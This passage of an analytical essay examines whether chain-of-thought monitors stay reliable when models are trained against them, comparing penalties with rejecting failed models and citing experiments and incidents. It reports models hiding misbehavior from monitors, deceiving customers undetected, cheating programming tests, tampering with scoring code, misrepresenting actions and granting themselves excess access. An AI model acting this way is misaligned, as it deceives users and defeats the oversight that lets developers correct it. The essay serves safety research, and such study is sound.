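*Monitorability Is Trainable* adds a constraint to discourage such codes. A penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, limits how far the model's answers to a given piece of reasoning can depart from those of its starting version. If the model began to use an arbitrary word to mean "heads", its answers after that word would differ from the starting version's, and the penalty would apply. The constraint does little to prevent a code that the starting version could already work out from context. The method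 also concentrates on the least informative reasoning in each group, so the model can't raise its average by improving texts that were already clear.

The researchers tried this method on three models with degraded reasoning, without task rewards, labels of good and bad behavior, or feedback from a monitor. One was the cheating programmer from the previous section, and another was a customer-support model that denied product defects. The customer-support model had learned to obscure its reasoning by training on documents about a monitor that would have it shut down, without any reinforcement learning against a monitor.

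| | Misbehavior before | Misbehavior after | Share a monitor caught before | Share a monitor caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on programming tests | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Denying product defects | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

These figures imply that undetected cheating fell from about 85% of attempts to 17%, and undetected denials from about 34% to 2%. The programming monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. Its false positive rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%, and the share of correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Without the constraint, the monitor caught more of the cheating (54.5%), but its false positive rate was 20.1%, and only 20.7% of programs were correct.

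The third model had learned to keep its reasoning short, which saved computation but left out steps that a monitor would need. On difficult science questions, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability while preserving 80.2% of the savings. On competition mathematics, which was not part of the training, it recovered 23.6% of the lost monitorability.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues distinguish two ways in which monitorability can improve. In revelation, the model behaves as before, but its reasoning now shows what it is doing. In replacement, the model adopts different reasoning that leads to different behavior. The programming model improved mainly by replacement, producing more of the kind of reasoning that had always led it to correct code. This improvement is welcome, but it depended on the model already being able to solve many of the problems honestly, which corresponds to a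 high q in the invented example.

The clearest sign of revelation comes from one of three safety benchmarks used to train a model that had not been deliberately degraded. On that benchmark, the model's rate of unsafe answers barely changed, from 21.9% to 22.8%, but two text monitors and an activation probe got better at predicting which answers would be unsafe. Each detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers, rose by about 5 points. All three also improved on the other two benchmarks. None of them had influenced the training, so these gains can't be specific to a training monitor.

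All three degraded models came from deliberate experiments. Nobody has shown that the method would repair reasoning that deteriorated during ordinary development, or that the improvements would survive further training against a monitor.

### Several detectors at once

A developer could also try to raise t′ by training with several detectors. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay, argues that this may be safe if the detectors are strong and diverse enough. Each detector has blind spots, but concealment succeeds only where all of those blind spots overlap. Even if such concealment exists, it may be so different from what the model usually does that training never reaches it. The essay says only a few results support this idea and recommends caution.

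How much a second detector adds depends on how often it misses the same texts as the first. Suppose two detectors each flag 30% of concealed cheating, and the developer applies a single penalty if either raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the texts and together catch 51%. With L = 1 and q = 0.6, this makes honesty the better choice, which neither detector could do alone. If they miss exactly the same texts, they catch only 30% together, and concealment is the better choice. Honesty is better as long as the correlation between their misses is below about 0.52.

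Training can increase the correlation between the two detectors' errors because it rewards texts that both miss, so errors that looked independent before training may overlap almost completely afterward.

How the developer combines the detectors' verdicts may affect how easily this happens. If each detector has its own penalty, the model can learn to evade them one at a time. If there is a single penalty whenever either detector raises an alarm, the model gains nothing until it evades both. If one text in 1,000 evades each detector and their errors are independent, only one in a million evades both, so the model may never write such a text during training.

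Anwar, Bakker and colleagues' analysis of monitor errors helps explain when two detectors would fail on different texts. They divide these errors into an information gap, when the monitor can't predict the model's behavior from its reasoning, and an elicitation error, when the monitor is wrong about whether the resulting behavior is the kind it is meant to detect. Giving the same monitor a second prompt mainly addresses the elicitation error. It probably won't help with a code the monitor can't read, and another language model trained on similar text may not be able to read it either.

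Monitors from different developers can also fail together because the text is misleading. One of Fu and colleagues' test prompts concerned an app that promised privacy but collected user data. Before training, the model wrote in its reasoning that it rejected the pressure to deceive people for downloads, but its answer still advertised the app as private. Monitors from Qwen, Meta and OpenAI each judged this reasoning four times, and they identified the influence in only one of the 12 judgments. After training, they identified it in all 12. Adding more detectors that read only the reasoning is unlikely to help much when the reasoning misdescribes the decision.

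Detectors that use different kinds of evidence should have less correlated errors. A hidden test of a program gives the same result whatever the chain of thought contains. A probe of the model's own activations might detect something that the text omits, although training can change those activations too. Cundy and Gleave's probe examined how the original model processed the finished reply, so it still depended on the text, and a change of wording could fool it as it could fool a text monitor.

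A developer can check how much two detectors' errors overlap by counting the texts that both miss. If each detector misses 100 of 1,000 texts known to contain hidden reasoning, and their errors are independent, both will miss about 10 of the same texts. If they miss 80 of the same texts, the second detector adds very little. The texts for this check should come from a model that has already trained against at least one of the detectors, because ordinary texts reveal little about how well a model can learn to hide its reasoning.

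None of these experiments varied only the number of detectors used in training, so it remains unclear how much each additional detector would raise t′. Adding a detector to training also means the developer can no longer use it as an independent check on the finished model.

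## What it takes to keep a detector out of training

To check a finished model independently, a developer needs a held-out detector, one whose verdicts influenced neither the model's weights nor the design of its training. Even if the detector is left out of the reward function, its verdicts can still influence the model through a programming error, a filter on the training data, or an engineer's decision to restart a run. Some kinds of training also make a chain of thought less informative even when no verdict on it influences the model.

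### What "held out" means

A detector was held out if the developer would have run the same training and kept the same model even if the detector had returned random verdicts at every point before the final evaluation. This rules out any use of the detector in which a random verdict could have changed a weight, a training example, an environment or a choice between two models.

The definition applies to one detector and one model at a time. A developer can use a string filter in training and still hold out a probe, though the training may weaken the probe too if both detectors tend to miss the same texts. If the developer changes how the next model is trained because of what a held-out detector found in this one, that detector is no longer held out for the next model.

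A held-out detector can still work poorly. Holding it out only prevents training from favoring texts because that detector misses them. The model may still have read about the detector, or its reasoning may have become less informative to every reader. Replacing the detector's verdicts with random ones during training would not have changed either of these.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, shows how much can depend on keeping a detector out of training. Anthropic monitors reinforcement learning for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way the designers did not intend. To test the monitor, Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite reliably detected examples to make them less noticeable. With one attempt per example, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack still triggered enough alarms to count as a severe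 issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks no longer triggered enough alarms to count as severe. Anthropic considers the 50-attempt test unrealistically harsh because it does not train against this monitor. That argument is fair, but it makes the monitor's reliability depend on keeping it out of training, because training against it would give a model far more than 50 attempts.

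### Grading only the output

A developer might try to protect the chain of thought by showing graders only the model's final output. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) show two ways such training can still produce reasoning whose bad content a monitor can't detect.

A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalize and start to make its reasoning look safe too, because the same weights produce both. Korbak and colleagues had warned of this possibility.

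The other mechanism arises because each token a model writes depends on the ones before it. Safe-looking reasoning can therefore make a safe-looking output more likely. When that output earns a high reward, reinforcement learning makes both the output and the reasoning before it more likely.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model cheats on every programming problem and earns 1 point each time, and a monitor that reads only the code subtracts 0.5 when the cheating is obvious. When the model's reasoning openly plans the cheat, its code tends to be blunt, and the monitor penalizes it 60% of the time. When the reasoning is silent about the cheat, the code is subtler, and the monitor penalizes it 20% of the time. Open reasoning earns 0.7 on average and silent reasoning earns 0.9. Under the simplified training rule from the earlier example, a model that starts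 with equal shares of each writes silent reasoning about 98% of the time after 20 rounds, although no grader has read the reasoning.

In this example, a detector that reads the chain of thought would be held out, because nobody ran it during training, but it would still find almost nothing in the finished model.

The mechanisms also suggest possible remedies. If one network wrote the reasoning and another wrote the output, habits learned for the output would be less likely to spread to the reasoning. If the penalty for a bad output adjusted only the probabilities of the output tokens, it would not reinforce the reasoning that came before the output. The model might then learn to write innocent-looking code after openly planning to cheat, but a monitor could still read the plan. Drori and colleagues introduced two mitigations for these mechanisms and report that they gave a better combination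 of monitorability and task performance than regular training.

### Graders that see the reasoning by mistake

Graders can also receive the reasoning by accident. Anthropic says that it did not train Mythos Preview against monitors of its chain of thought or activations, with two exceptions. First, it trained the model to imitate some transcripts from earlier models that had been screened by filters with access to the reasoning. Second, a technical error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The affected tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

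A grader can see the reasoning without its score being affected. For example, a program that tests code might ignore any accompanying text. But in some of the affected episodes, the reasoning went to preference models, which score a text by how much people are expected to like it. Such a model might well give a lower score to a text containing an alarming plan, and Anthropic accepts that this would have put some pressure on the reasoning.

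The monitors that Anthropic uses to judge the finished model took no direct part in this, so the error would not disqualify them under the thought experiment. But a preference model that marks down alarming passages probably misses some of the same ones as a monitor that looks for them.

Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview. The model solved math problems equally well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, which is evidence that it was not encoding information in the exact wording. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task without being noticed, it succeeded in 3.8% of transcripts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic describes this as a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what its reasoning contains. The cause could be the exposure, the model's greater general ability,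 or both.

A developer could learn more by comparing the affected tasks with similar ones where no grader saw the reasoning. If the exposure taught the model to hide things, its reasoning should be harder to monitor in the affected tasks. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because the habit might have spread to all tasks, as it did between characters' names in Skaf and colleagues' experiment.

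Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two further incidents. A separate error in training Opus 4.6 showed graders the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Even an exposure this small might matter near the end, since little training remains to undo its effects. Graders also saw the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

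One contributor to the post guesses that Anthropic's models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but doubts that the accidents are the main reason. He suspects that the models don't clearly separate reasoning from output and do some of their thinking in the output, where graders see it. If he is right, ordinary output grading has done more than the accidents to make these models less open about their reasoning.

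Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping such pressure off its models' reasoning, but OpenAI has also had to study the problem. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites a May 2026 study on OpenAI's alignment blog about the consequences of accidentally grading chains of thought.

Human raters can also pass information about the reasoning to a grader. Korbak and colleagues point out that seeing the chain of thought next to the output may influence raters' ratings. A reward model trained on those ratings would carry that influence into later training, even if it reads only outputs.

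Training pressure on one model can also affect later models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview imitated transcripts from earlier models. Those models had imitated still older ones, going back to models that Anthropic had given some incentive to minimize harmful content in their reasoning. A detector used years ago could therefore have shaped a model that the developer never trained against it. To apply the thought experiment properly, one has to imagine that the detector's verdicts were random from the earliest of these models onward.

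### Choosing runs, checkpoints and environments

A detector left out of the reward function still affects the finished model if developers use it to help decide which runs to continue, which checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to release, or which training environments to repair.

Korbak and colleagues warn that using a chain-of-thought monitor to find and patch loopholes could put evolutionary pressure on the reasoning over several training runs. Suppose a set of environments has 20 loopholes. A model exploits all of them, but its reasoning mentions only 15. The developer fixes those 15 and trains a new model from the same starting point. If the new model behaves like the first, it will exploit the remaining 5 without mentioning them. The repairs would still be worthwhile because they reduce cheating, but the share of exploited loopholes that the monitor detects would fall from 75%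 to zero, and a developer who relied on the monitor would think the cheating had stopped.

Choosing between checkpoints raises a similar problem. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers could go back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability declines during training. This may be sensible, but the score used to make the choice is then no longer independent evidence about the chosen checkpoint. Using a detector to choose one of ten checkpoints gives it much less influence than penalizing every output would, but the choice still fails the thought experiment, because random scores could have led the developer to choose a different checkpoint.

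Anthropic says it does not train directly against its training monitors, alignment audits or deployment monitors, although it sometimes acts on what they find. It compares its procedure to the usual split of machine learning data into training, validation and test sets. The monitors and audits serve as the test set. When they reveal a problem, Anthropic builds a simple evaluation that recreates it and uses that evaluation to compare remedies. The training data for the remedy comes from a third source.

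In early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself more access than it should have or used destructive workarounds. Anthropic added training environments that provoke and penalize such behavior. It deliberately made these environments different from its evaluations and gave no reward in them for completing the task. This is a good precaution because the model gains nothing by hiding misbehavior that earns no reward.

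By the strict definition, a monitor is no longer held out once its findings have changed the training, even if the developer responded carefully. Anthropic's procedure prevents the model from learning from a verdict on each output, and its search for root causes makes a superficial fix less likely. But comparing the monitor to a test set is generous, because a test set that has prompted changes to a model no longer gives an unbiased estimate of that model's performance.

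### Documents about the monitor

A model can also learn about a detector from documents in its training data, as the customer-support model in the previous section did. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels tested whether knowing about a detector changes how a model reasons.

The researchers first fine-tuned eight models on synthetic documents that taught them a bad behavior, such as hiding known product defects from customers. They then trained two versions of each model on equal numbers of further documents. The control was trained on more documents about the behavior. The monitor-aware version was instead trained on documents describing a monitor that looks for signs of the behavior in the chain of thought, and stating that detection leads to shutdown. Neither version was trained on examples of chains of thought.

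Undetected deception increased in all eight models. The responses of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, including those in scenarios without a defect, show the difference:

| | Deceptive and detected | Deceptive and undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 44.7% | 1.7% |
| Monitor-aware | 12.0% | 25.7% |

The monitor caught about 96% of the control's deception but only 32% of the monitor-aware version's. The monitor-aware version still used its reasoning to deceive. With reasoning on, it deceived customers undetected in 25.7% of responses, but with reasoning off, it deceived them in only 16.6%, detected or not. Its chains of thought often discussed in general terms what to tell the customer, without mentioning the defect.

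A reader of the researchers' summary proposed a less sinister explanation. The scenarios contained a rule against revealing internal information to outsiders, and the model may have applied this rule to its reasoning once it believed an outsider was reading it. Haskins and colleagues leave open whether the models drew conclusions about the monitor or just learned to avoid certain concepts, but the monitor misses most of the deception in either case.

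The effect was smaller when the behavior required more reasoning. In another task, the models had to write a complete command to steal credentials. Detection fell by 7.4% on the turns where GPT-OSS-120B wrote the command and by 22.5% on other turns, where it had been mentioning the secret task unnecessarily.

Training against a monitor can also be more dangerous when the model has information about the monitor. When a monitor penalized GPT-OSS-120B for reasoning about a loophole in programming tests, versions that had read about the monitor learned to cheat undetected about 40% faster than controls.

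The documents described the monitor but contained none of its verdicts on the models' own texts, so it could still count as held out. A developer who also wants a model not to know about a detector has to keep descriptions of it out of the training data. It is uncertain how much this would help with a real model. The synthetic documents gave the models far more concentrated exposure than ordinary training data would, and Haskins and colleagues say their results show what can happen, not that it is likely in today's models.

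Filtering would not prevent a model from inferring that it is being monitored. OpenAI reports that metagaming, its term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, increased in alignment tests, capability tests and games. It recommends studying metagaming throughout training, partly because models may stop expressing it legibly.

A model must also be able to control its reasoning to hide anything there. Among the eight models that Haskins and colleagues tested, those that were better at following instructions about how to reason also tended to evade the monitor more successfully, with a correlation of 0.80. Eight models, several from the same families, are too few to establish a cause. Control over reasoning also seems easy to increase by accident. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) fine-tuned four models on 240 examples of following instructions in their reasoning, and their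 average success on different instructions of this kind rose from 2.9% to 8.8%.

### Rewards that favor the wrong behavior

A model's reasoning can fail to reveal misbehavior even when no detector is involved and the model has read nothing about one. Yan and Hewitt showed this with rewards that favored something other than what the prompt asked for. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded answers that exceeded it. In another, the model compared two responses that people liked equally, and received the highest reward for preferring the one from Google's Gemini to the one from Claude. In the third, the model solved programming problems and was rewarded only for programs that passed some tests and failed others. The researchers trained three models on each task, and trained controls with a correct reward.

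On average, the models trained with flawed rewards violated the purpose of the task 87% of the time, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations. Some answers were three times as long as the limit, although the reasoning was mostly about staying within it. Removing the limit from the prompt did not help on average, so the problem can arise without a direct contradiction between prompt and reward.

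The models learned a new behavior without ever mentioning it in their reasoning. The monitor's scores were low throughout training, so these results do not really show that the reasoning lost information it once contained. The tasks also make it easy to leave the behavior out of the reasoning, because a model needs little planning to write a long answer or to prefer one company's response.

One result is nevertheless close to encoded reasoning. The researchers gave an untrained model the reasoning of a model trained to exceed the word limit. This reasoning consisted largely of long lists of topics to cover. The untrained model then exceeded the limit about as often as it did when given reasoning with the goal written outright. The lists therefore influenced the output, even though the monitor usually did not flag the reasoning.

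Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy that does not use a monitor's verdicts. After a first training run, a language model compares outputs that earned different rewards and describes what the reward seems to favor. Training then starts again with this description in half of the prompts, and the model learns to produce the resulting texts without seeing the description. On average, the monitor then detected 85% of violations, up from 18%. It also raised more false alarms about the controls on the response-comparison task. A developer would have to train twice, but could keep the monitor out of training throughout.

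Penalizing long reasoning can have a similar but smaller effect. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained a model to keep its reasoning short. Before they tried to repair the damage, its monitorability on difficult science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, as rated by another language model.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

Outsiders can't easily explain why a particular model has become less monitorable, because there are so many possible causes. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the model's system card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to the passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI ran adversarial tests, in which it gave the model an incentive to evade the monitor, and other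 tests in which it did not interfere with what the model revealed.

OpenAI concludes that models like Astra could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. It has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in seemingly unrelated text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

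Some experts have focused on Astra's architecture, which Fortune (2026) describes as using looped Transformers. These pass information through the same layers more than once, allowing more computation before the model has to write anything down. Several of these experts told Fortune they were alarmed because other companies might copy the technique and take it further, not because the design necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Output grading, flawed rewards and pressure to reason briefly could also reduce monitorability, so a decline is weak evidence of whether a company kept its detectors out of training.

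OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research program. It has added results from its full set of monitorability tests to the system cards of several earlier models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, and has released datasets and code so that other developers can run many of the same tests. This makes trends easier to follow, but it also makes the tests available as training data for later models. Anthropic excludes public evaluation datasets from its training data by searching for canary strings, unique markers that authors include for this purpose, but news articles and blog posts about a test usually lack them.

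### What a developer would have to log

Nobody can tell from a finished model's weights whether a detector was held out, so the developer has to keep records during training that an outsider could check later.

| Way a detector or grader could affect the model | What to record | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| A grader sees the reasoning | The exact input to every reward function and grader | Change only the reasoning and see whether the reward changes |
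| A filter shapes the training data | What each filter could read, and which models wrote the data | Trace the data back through earlier models |
| A result influences the choice of a run or checkpoint | All runs and checkpoints, including rejected ones, and who saw which results | Compare the times of results and decisions |
| An alarm leads to a repaired environment | Each change and the evidence that prompted it | Look for changes that followed the detector's alarms |
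| The model reads about the detector | Where and when descriptions of it appeared | Search the training data |

Redwood Research suggests two ways to find graders that see the reasoning, one of which is to inspect 100 randomly chosen grader inputs. This has a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one affected episode if 8% of episodes are affected, but only about a 1% chance if 0.01% are. At that lower rate, the developer would need to inspect about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance. Sampling from every environment separately would help, because an error may be confined to a few of them.

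The other way is to change the reasoning automatically in many episodes, leave everything else the same, and recompute the reward. If the reward changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader is responding to the reasoning. Redwood Research estimates that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

This check would not reveal the effects of output grading or flawed rewards, since those graders never see the reasoning. To find those effects, the developer has to measure monitorability at several points during training. If staff used the held-out detector for this, they would see its results while they could still act on them. To avoid that, they could use a different detector during training, or save the checkpoints and run the held-out one after training ends.

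The developer also has to show that the detector did not change. Before training begins, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the detector's code, weights and threshold. A hash is a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the files, and it does not reveal their contents. The hash can't show that nobody ran the detector early, but an outside organization could show this by holding the only copy and recording each use.

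Even complete records would miss some of a detector's influence on training. An engineer who saw its alarms on one project may design the next one differently without writing down why. The clearest evidence comes from a detector that nobody ran on this model or its predecessors until the final weights were fixed, because its results could not have influenced those weights. If the developer then retrains the model because of what that detector found, checking the retrained model requires another unused detector.

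## Training against a detector compared with rejecting models that fail it

When a finished model fails a check, its developer can train it again with a penalty for whatever the detector flags, or discard it and train another without the penalty. Either way, the detector is no longer held out. In 2025 Matt MacDermott argued that discarding models can still work where a penalty fails, because the two uses of the detector are so different.

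### MacDermott's argument

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* restates his argument, which uses an invented example. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developer intends, but only one idea in ten works. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. However, a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails the test would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

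If the developer tries 100 ideas picked at random, the expected results are:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 9 | 1 |
| Misaligned | 9 | 81 |

Half of the models that pass are aligned, so a developer who discards every failed model and draws another idea until one passes has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned model. Since 18% of models pass, the developer needs about 5.6 training runs (1/0.18) on average.

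Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds, the chance that a model is aligned divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned) = (10/90) × (0.9/0.1) = 1.

The ratio of the two pass rates, here 9, is called the likelihood ratio. It measures how much a pass should change the developer's beliefs about the model.

Suppose the developer instead penalizes failing the test during training. Each of the 81 misaligned models that would have failed is close to a misaligned model that passes. If training moves all 81 to those passing versions, and moves the one failing aligned model to an aligned version that passes, all 100 models pass and only 10 are aligned. Passing the test then no longer raises the chance that a model is aligned above the original 10%.

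In MacDermott's example, a developer who detects misalignment can throw the model away and try a different idea. He was responding to the view that the developer must either stop developing AI or train against the detector.

### Why a penalty might do better than 10%

The 50% figure follows arithmetically from the assumptions, but the 10% figure, as MacDermott acknowledges, depends on how the penalty changes the path that training takes. Developers train models by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that most reduces a measure of error. If an evasive model is nearby, evasion is likely, but gradient descent may not move toward that model, for example if doing so would greatly increase the error on the rest of the training objective. A penalty applied from the start could also steer the model before it has become misaligned, when the nearest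 model that passes the detector may be an aligned one.

We can calculate how often this would have to happen for a penalty to match rejection. Let c be the share of the 81 failing misaligned models that the penalty makes aligned, and suppose the others learn to pass without becoming aligned. Then 10 + 81c of the 100 models are aligned. This is about 26 if c is 20%, and c has to be about 49% for it to reach 50 and match rejection.

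MacDermott's estimate of 10% assumes, in effect, that c is zero. Cundy and Gleave's experiments with lie detectors produced both honest and evasive models, so that assumption is too pessimistic for some combinations of detector and training method. Training with the penalty also takes one run, while rejecting models that fail the detector takes an average of 5.6.

### How good the test has to be

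The result for rejection depends heavily on the share of misaligned models that pass. If 20% pass instead of 10%, the chance that a passing model is aligned drops from 50% to 33%. If only 5% pass, it rises to 67%.

To measure this rate, researchers need models they know are misaligned, but deliberate misbehavior can look like a mistake, as in the earlier password-logging example. *Misalignment classifiers* points to some clearer cases. For example, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, observed agents that knowingly broke the rules by tampering with the code that scored their work, and could later acknowledge it. But a test that catches such blatant cheating might catch far fewer models that hide their misbehavior.

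The error rates in MacDermott's example are also for whole models, not individual texts. A detector that flags 90% of encoded texts from various models might still miss every encoded text from one of them, if that model uses a code the detector can't recognize. In that case, checking 10,000 of the model's texts instead of 100 would not help.

MacDermott accepts that rejection would achieve little with a poor test and few good ideas. If 1% of ideas produce aligned models, and those models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1/99 to 2/99, a chance of about 2%. If aligned models pass 90% of the time and misaligned ones 45%, nearly half of all models would pass. The developer would probably get a passing model within two or three runs, but would have hardly more reason to trust it than before the test.

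A second test can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose it has the same error rates as the test in the original example. On average, 8.1 of the 9 aligned models that pass the first test also pass the second, as do 0.9 of the 9 misaligned ones. So 8.1 of the 9 models that pass both are aligned, or 90%, though the developer now needs about 11 runs to find a model that passes both. If the two tests always make the same errors, the second adds nothing, and the chance that a passing model is aligned remains 50%. If half of the misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the second, the chance is 64%.

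Several weak tests can also combine into a strong one, but the number of runs needed increases quickly. If 1% of models are aligned, a model must pass seven independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of two, before the chance that it is aligned exceeds half (56%). If each test passes 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, fewer than 1% of all models pass all seven, so the developer needs about 118 runs on average to get one that does. More than half of the aligned models would fail at least one test.

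### Ideas that succeed or fail together

MacDermott's calculation treats each idea as having an independent 10% chance of success. In practice, alignment might be easy enough that many ideas work, or so hard that none do. The ideas may also all come from the same researchers, and two training runs may differ only in a few settings.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy and half of the ideas work, and an 80% chance that it is hard and none do. On average, one idea in ten still works. If the first model passes the test, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But every failure is evidence that alignment is hard, and that a later pass is a false one:

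| Failures before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 6% |

A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will get an aligned model only 18% of the time, because a misaligned model eventually passes even when no idea works. This still beats the 10% from a penalty that produces only evasion, but by much less than in the original example.

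Stopping early helps. A developer that gives up after two failures gets a passing model about 30% of the time, and that model has a 45% chance of being aligned. Developers should therefore limit the number of attempts in advance, and anyone assessing a released model should ask how many models failed before it.

### Learning from failures

Developers usually try to find out why a model failed, and they may keep much of the work that went into it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI canceled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had misrepresented its actions to users more often than earlier versions and had acted without authorization. OpenAI planned to keep the base architecture and use more reinforcement learning to develop later GPT-6 models. Nearly two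 months later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If GPT-6.2 Astra came from further training of the rejected model, it was a revision rather than a fresh draw, and MacDermott's 50% doesn't apply to such cases.

Developers can do better by learning from failed attempts than by trying ideas at random. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* notes that researchers who can detect misalignment can study how to prevent it by iterating against their detectors, which is more useful when the detectors are more robust. Suppose a developer raises the share of ideas that work from 10% to 30% by studying failures. If the test remains as good as before, a model that passes it has a 79% chance of being aligned.

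But the developer also learns from the same failures what the test reacts to, and a revision may remove only that. If 40% of misaligned models can now pass, the chance falls to 49%, so the better ideas have gained the developer nothing. These two cases are hard to distinguish by test results alone, because more models pass in both.

This is a form of overfitting to a validation set, which is data that developers keep out of training but use to choose between versions of a model. If they make many choices this way, they tend to end up with a version that suits the peculiarities of that data and does less well on new data. MacDermott acknowledges this risk but says it is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to the training data. One likely reason is that each validation result gives a developer so little information. Six pass-or-fail verdicts convey at most 6 bits, whereas the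 training run described earlier collects 512,000 verdicts. This protection is weaker if engineers read the texts that the detector flagged and redesign the training around them.

### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In MacDermott's example, passing the test raises the chance of alignment to 50% if nobody optimizes for it, but optimizing with a penalty may leave the chance at 10%. He points out that rejection avoids this problem even though it also selects for passing. If the ideas are independent and the pass mark is fixed, a later draw that passes is as likely to be aligned as a first draw that passes.

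Setting a pass mark in advance and accepting the first model that reaches it is safer than training many models and keeping the one with the best score. Suppose one model in 1,000 fools the detector completely and outscores any model that doesn't, and 18% of all models pass. The first model to pass then has about a 0.6% chance of being one that fools the detector completely. If the developer instead keeps the best of 10 models, the chance is about 1%, and with 1,000 models it is 63%. No developer trains 1,000 of its largest models from scratch, but comparing hundreds of checkpoints or small variations is feasible.

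Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because a longer run is more likely to exploit flaws in the reward model. Westover and Khandelwal note that researchers limit the number of training steps for this reason, and that selecting against a reward model works only up to a point. A developer that penalizes detected reasoning could also stop early, but it would have to know when evading the detector starts to increase the model's reward.

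### The cost of another run

An average of 5.6 runs is expensive, and a developer might need many more. In the original example, a developer who can afford only three runs has a 45% chance of getting a model that passes, and a 95% chance requires 16 runs. If every model fails, the developer may be tempted to release one anyway, even though each has only about a 1% chance of being aligned.

Developers can save money by going back to an earlier checkpoint instead of starting over. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* says that the next attempt's chance of success depends partly on how far back they go and partly on how much they learned from the tests about what went wrong. Repeating only the last stage of training is much cheaper than repeating everything, but if the problem began before that stage, every new attempt inherits it and fails for the same reason.

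Testing models partway through training saves money, because the developer can stop a bad run before paying for the rest of it. A half-trained model may also be less able to cheat on the test. But a model that was aligned when it passed could become misaligned later, so the developer still needs to test it at the end of training.

### The correlation between training and validation

A published reply to MacDermott disputes his sharp distinction between training and validation. Ordinary training already rewards many traits that tend to go with alignment, such as giving answers that people judge honest, so it also affects how models do on a test the developer saves for the end. The developer has no special reason to preserve the overlap between training and the test that exists before adding a penalty, and it is sometimes better to increase that overlap and sometimes to reduce it.

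The reply applies Bayes' rule to any training method, whether or not it uses the detector. Training with the detector probably makes a pass less informative, but it may also produce more aligned models. It is better than rejection if it raises the odds of alignment by a larger factor than it lowers the likelihood ratio. If a penalty reduces the likelihood ratio from 9, its value in the original example, to 1, a pass is no longer evidence of alignment. Training with the detector is then better than rejection only if it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%.

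A penalty could even reduce the likelihood ratio below 1. Suppose the detector flags models that confess to mistakes. An honest model that makes a few small errors might fail, while a deceptive one learns never to confess and passes. If half of the aligned models and all of the misaligned ones pass, a model that passes has only about a 5% chance of being aligned, and the developer would do better to release the first model it trains without testing it.

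I think the reply is right that the distinction is one of degree, and that MacDermott overstates his case when he calls training against a detector "doomed". His arithmetic is still a good argument for rejection when a developer has a decent detector, can do several training runs, and has ideas different enough to fail for different reasons. With only one run, a developer who relies on rejection has just an 18% chance of getting a model that passes.

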